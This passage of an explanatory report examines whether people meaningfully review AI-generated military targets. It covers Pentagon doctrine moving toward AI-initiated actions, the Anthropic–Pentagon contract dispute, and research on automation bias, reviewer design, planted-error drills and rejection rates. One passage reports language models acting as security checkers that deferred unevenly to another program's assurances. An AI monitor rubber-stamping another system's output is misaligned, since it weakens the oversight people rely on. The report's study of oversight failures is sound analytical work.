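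According to InfoCom, some observers and former military officials think supporters should be ready to start a process outside the convention, as countries did to ban landmines in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the states with the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

### Policies that reduce human approval

In April 2026, while diplomats argued over how to describe human control, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that planned for less of it. The Pentagon did not announce the doctrine, but Bloomberg later obtained it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays that the document foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift people from being in the loop to being on it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous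 systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true today without contradicting the doctrine, which describes the future. The official's wording also leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical.

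The Pentagon is also building an organisation to buy and use such weapons on a large scale. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the start of its initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The president can create the command without Congress, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

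The command does not by itself reduce human control, since people may steer many of its drones. But its approved mission is about building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and it is due to start work about a year before the UN group finishes.

Britain may be moving in the same direction. The Russian site 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain could let AI choose targets in war. That would not necessarily break with British policy, which since 2022 has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. NATO's principles are no stricter. They call for responsibility and traceability but do not specify who must approve a strike, so a member could drop an approval step without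 breaking them.

### A limit written into a contract

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that it allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. In a January 2026 strategy, he had already told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. When neither side gave way, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

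In their public statements, Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than on who should decide about their use. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be needed for defence. The Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions.

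Each side has a reasonable concern. The Pentagon does not want a supplier to withdraw a tool in the middle of a war, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Anthropic knows its models' weaknesses better than most customers do. Neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law would not have replaced the limit the company wanted. A government can also rewrite its own directive, whereas changing a contract normally requires both parties to agree.

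The Pentagon responded by switching to other suppliers, which shows how weak that protection is when the customer can leave. The June memorandum goes further, directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It also calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or prevent its use, though a supplier could still object to a particular use.

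Even if Anthropic had won, its limit on weapons would still have allowed people to approve strikes with little review. According to the Post, the US military used Claude to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. People approved those strikes, so the weapons were not fully autonomous, however briefly anyone looked at each target. To enforce a stricter clause, the company would have to know how long officers spent on each approval and how often they refused, but the Pentagon keeps that information on classified networks.

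## Ways to keep human review effective

Whether an officer notices a playground on a supposed naval base depends on what the officer has learned to look for, what the screen shows and how much time there is. Treaties and contracts cannot make the officer notice, but researchers have tested ways to improve each of these three factors. Most of the tests involved civilians and everyday tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people follow AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices.

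Experts doing their own work may need less help to avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on realistic tasks, whereas five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. An analyst whose commander counts targets has a similar reason to hurry, so expertise may protect against automation bias less in a targeting cell than in a clinic.

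### Training

Many governments have endorsed training as a remedy for automation bias, but lectures about it may not help much. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which checklists and other measures used at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. The military evidence is mixed. The West Point cadets' better results may not be due to training, and retraining did not fully solve the Patriot crews' problem.

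Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose teaching operators and commanders how the software fails, for example by understating civilian harm because its users seem to want a low figure. Practice with a system that makes such mistakes will probably teach this better than a list of them. The practice should come early, because people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

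People can draw the wrong lesson from a few errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged beer or book reviews or answered law-school admission questions with the help of AI. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. Another made several mistakes alone and then followed every recommendation. If software fails in towns but does well in open desert, an exercise that inserts errors at random may teach officers to distrust it everywhere. The trainer has to reproduce the software's real pattern of errors and check that pattern again after each major update.

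### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who form their own view first can compare it with the machine's. Designers can encourage this with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. In an early test, Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. Software suggested answers, but it misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

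The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient. The middle row is an estimate from the other two.

| Software's suggestion | No software | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. People using these designs still did much worse on the questions where the software was wrong than people without any software. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the forcing designs also made people reject more good advice, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. A targeting cell might accept that trade-off, since rejecting a good recommendation loses a target while accepting a bad one can kill a family.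 The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so an armed force that chooses software by user ratings could end up with the version its staff check least.

Later results are mixed. The 2026 review still counts forcing among the methods that help, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Targeting is more like judging whether a person is dangerous than like finding the bread in a photograph. Making an officer decide whether a man is a fighter before seeing the software's judgement also helps little if the only evidence is the file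 the software compiled.

Talbert proposes a milder version, in which analysts see the software's recommendation first and its confidence only after they have recorded a judgement. This keeps a high confidence score from influencing their judgement, but they still know which building the software chose.

### What the screen shows

Explaining a machine's recommendations can make its wrong advice more persuasive. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judging beer reviews were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent when they saw the software's recommendation and confidence. Adding an explanation did not improve on this, with people right 88 per cent of the time. On the beer reviews and on a set of law questions, highlighting or stating the reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

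According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Two dated photographs of the same building would probably make checking that easy, but a note that a man shares a chat group with a militant would not.

Showing uncertainty has had little measurable effect, according to the 2026 review. One reason may be that people tend to accept recommendations above a certain confidence score, including wrong ones. Of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used the score, about a quarter had a cut-off above which they were likely to accept the recommendation.

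Software can also withhold its uncertain predictions. A study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found that withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where people miss something that is there. In targeting, an officer might take a blank space on the map to mean that no civilians are present, when the software had withheld an uncertain prediction.

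No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of showing how old the data are. At Minab, prominently showing the date when the building's use was last confirmed might have prompted someone to look for a newer image. A "last reviewed" date could have been recent enough to give false reassurance, because several people had reviewed the entry over the years without updating it. Even showing the date of last confirmation would stop working if hundreds of entries carried old dates, because planners would soon get used to them.

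The effort needed to disagree with the software also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Talbert warns against screens on which approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five. He also wants the person who authorises a strike to explain in one sentence why this target qualifies now. He concedes that this could become a ritual. Staff who already use chatbots to draft memos could also easily have one write the sentence. The reason would be harder to fake if it had to cite evidence from outside the software's own file.

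### A second reviewer with different evidence

Second opinions are among the methods the 2026 review found helpful. Talbert would have one person find a target and another authorise the strike, as American practice already does for targets that appear at short notice. But a second person who sees the recommendation and a colleague's approval has two reasons to agree before the check begins. A blind reviewer would instead see only the location and the raw evidence, and say what is there.

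Blind review is hard to achieve in a targeting cell, because a reviewer who sees only recommended targets knows that the software chose them all. The cell could mix in ordinary buildings, but this would add work.

Two reviewers who consult the same database are not independent, even if the cell hides their answers from each other. Suppose 100 targets on a list are wrong, 60 for reasons visible in the usual images and 40 because of old database entries. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the visible errors but trusts the database finds 48. Adding an equally good colleague with the same evidence raises the total to about 58. Adding instead a weaker colleague who consults other sources and catches half of each kind of error raises it from 48 to 74.

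Bansal and colleagues argue that a less accurate member of a team of people and AI can be valuable if that member's errors are independent of the others'. An army short of reviewers may therefore gain more from giving one reviewer access to business listings and recent photographs than from hiring another expert to read the same file.

### Limits on speed and volume

Armed forces could limit how many targets each person reviews in a day, or set a minimum time for each review. The evidence that this would help is mixed. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment was one of the designs that helped, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias. A minimum time also cannot make an officer read a file, since they can open it and do something else until the button becomes active.

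The time that review takes is easier to estimate. If an army wants to strike 1,000 targets a day and each needs half an hour of review, it needs 500 hours of work, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A cell of twenty could review only 320 targets a day, and some of the other 680 might be missile launchers that fire in the meantime. Review also reduces the speed that is much of the reason for buying the software.

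Review need not cause much delay for buildings that planners have had on their lists for years. Staff could have reviewed the Minab site thoroughly in peacetime and then, on the day, checked only for changes. They can't prepare this way for a mobile launcher that appeared ten minutes ago. Talbert accepts machine speed in missile defence but wants to keep deliberate strikes slow where judgement matters most. However, exempting urgent targets from a limit gives commanders a reason to call more targets urgent, so an inspector would need to track how often they do.

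### Software that argues against a target

Maven now has functions that look for reasons to disqualify a target. Boredom does not affect such software, but reviewers may treat the lack of an objection as approval.

Suppose 100 targets on a list are wrong, and reviewers alone would catch 50. New software flags 70 of the 100, and the reviewers catch 63 of those. But they check the rest less carefully and catch only three of the remaining 30, for a total of 66. This is more than 50, but they would have caught 78 if they had stayed as careful as before. If the software flags only 40 of the wrong targets and the reviewers become just as careless about the rest, they catch 36 of those flagged and six of the other 60. That total of 42 is lower than the 50 they would have caught without the software.

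Giving people reasons to doubt a machine's recommendation does not always improve their decisions. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues' software highlighted the words that pointed to each possible answer. People accepted wrong advice less often but were no more accurate overall. A later version showed the evidence for the other answer only when the software was unsure. People then agreed with those unsure recommendations less often, again without a significant gain in accuracy. They may have become suspicious without knowing the right answer.

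A machine that checks another machine can also defer to it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested whether language models that search computer code for security flaws over-relied on the assurances of another analysis program. It reports that their deference was uneven. Software that argues against targets should therefore probably not see the first system's conclusion, and it also needs other data. It should also list what it checked, because a planner learns much less from "no objection" than from "newest image from 2019, no business listings searched".

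### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Airports check whether baggage screeners are still paying attention with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. They do this because real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and because people detect rare objects less often. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

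Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting mistakes in AI advice to test whether users catch them. An investigator first chooses a kind of mistake that is subtle enough to test users but that they could catch without the software. The investigator then assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm and corrects the people who failed, starting with a simple warning. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results, so the effect of such drills on over-reliance remains untested.

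A targeting cell would also need enough planted errors to learn anything. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the observed catch rate *p* is 0.8 and the number of tests *n* is 50. With *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077

The true catch rate therefore lies roughly between 67 and 89 per cent. On a list with 100 real errors, between 11 and 33 would get through. If reviewers caught 200 of 250 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 75 and 84 per cent. Scoring one analyst on even 50 planted errors would take 83 days if the analyst reviewed 60 targets a day and one in a hundred was planted.

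The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every target catches every error. The test therefore also needs to include targets that investigators know to be valid.

The calculation assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. Screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that some planted threats looked wrong, and 34 per cent of those in a larger sample had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot fakes can score well and still miss a real bomb. In targeting, investigators can plant only errors they have thought of, so a cell that catches every mislabelled school might still miss cases where someone else has borrowed a suspect's phone.

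When fake targets are used to test reviewers, a fake that someone approves must never lead to a strike. An airport can tell a screener that the gun on the screen was not real, but a fault in a targeting drill could send a missile to an invented target. Hunter and colleagues propose running drills for nuclear command only in a training environment. The same seems wise for any team whose approvals reach a weapon within minutes, although people who know they are training may check more carefully than usual. For strikes planned days ahead, staff could mix fakes with real targets and remove them before anyone assigns a weapon.

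Drills can also make users too distrustful, or anxious that someone is always trying to trick them, so Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each one. With debriefings in place, a commander could run the same drill at several speeds to see how far the catch rate falls when reviewers have two minutes instead of twenty. The commander could then use the results, rather than a guess, to set a limit on volume.

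### What a very low rejection rate proves

Without planted errors, an inspector may have only the share of targets that reviewers reject, which depends on several things at once:

*rejection rate* = *share of list wrong* × *share of errors caught* + *share of list sound* × *share of sound targets rejected*

A cell's rejection rate does not show how many errors its reviewers miss. Suppose two cells each reject 1 per cent of their targets, and every rejection is correct. If 1 per cent of the first cell's targets were wrong, its reviewers caught every error. If 20 per cent of the second cell's targets were wrong, its reviewers let through 19 wrongful targets in every hundred on the list. The rate may also look low because analysts withdraw doubtful targets before the formal review.

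The reviewers' rejection rate is much more informative alongside an independent estimate of how much of the target list was wrong. If an audit finds errors in 10 per cent of the targets that reached the reviewers, and they rejected 1 per cent, they caught at most one error in ten. Neither an army nor its critics can tell from the rejection rate alone whether reviewers are being careful or rubber-stamping.

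### Whether requiring human oversight can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human oversight without evidence that it works. In 2022 he examined 41 policies on the human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. A government can answer complaints about the software by pointing to the person who approves its output. Green says in a 2025 article by Hindi, in *Green*, that this person often has a tight schedule and many cases to review.

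Green's argument applies readily to targeting. If officials knew that a target list was 10 per cent wrong and nobody would check it, they might refuse to use it. The promise of a review makes the list acceptable, even if the reviewers catch almost none of the errors.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught machines' errors in some studies. They think oversight can work if the person has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. The Minab reviewers could have stopped the strike but didn't know enough about the situation. Abraham's sources describe officers who had to treat Lavender's output as an order, so they had no power to change the outcome, however much they knew.

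Sterz and colleagues also point to designs that make better use of people. In one, the software offers a short set of answers that has a known probability of containing the right one, and a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people were more accurate with this design than when they chose from every possible answer. A commander using it would see several possible headquarters instead of one highlighted building.

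The two positions are compatible, because oversight can work under good conditions and still fail under the conditions governments provide. They differ more on what should happen when nobody knows which conditions apply. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them. An army at war may reply that it cannot wait, and that a reviewer who catches a few errors is better than none. That is true if the army would use the software anyway, but not if it is willing to use the software only because a reviewer is there.

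Planted errors could supply the evidence Green asks for, but an army could also advertise an 80 per cent catch rate measured on errors that were easy to spot. Someone outside the command would need to choose the errors, set the required catch rate before the test, and have the authority to suspend the software if reviewers missed that rate.
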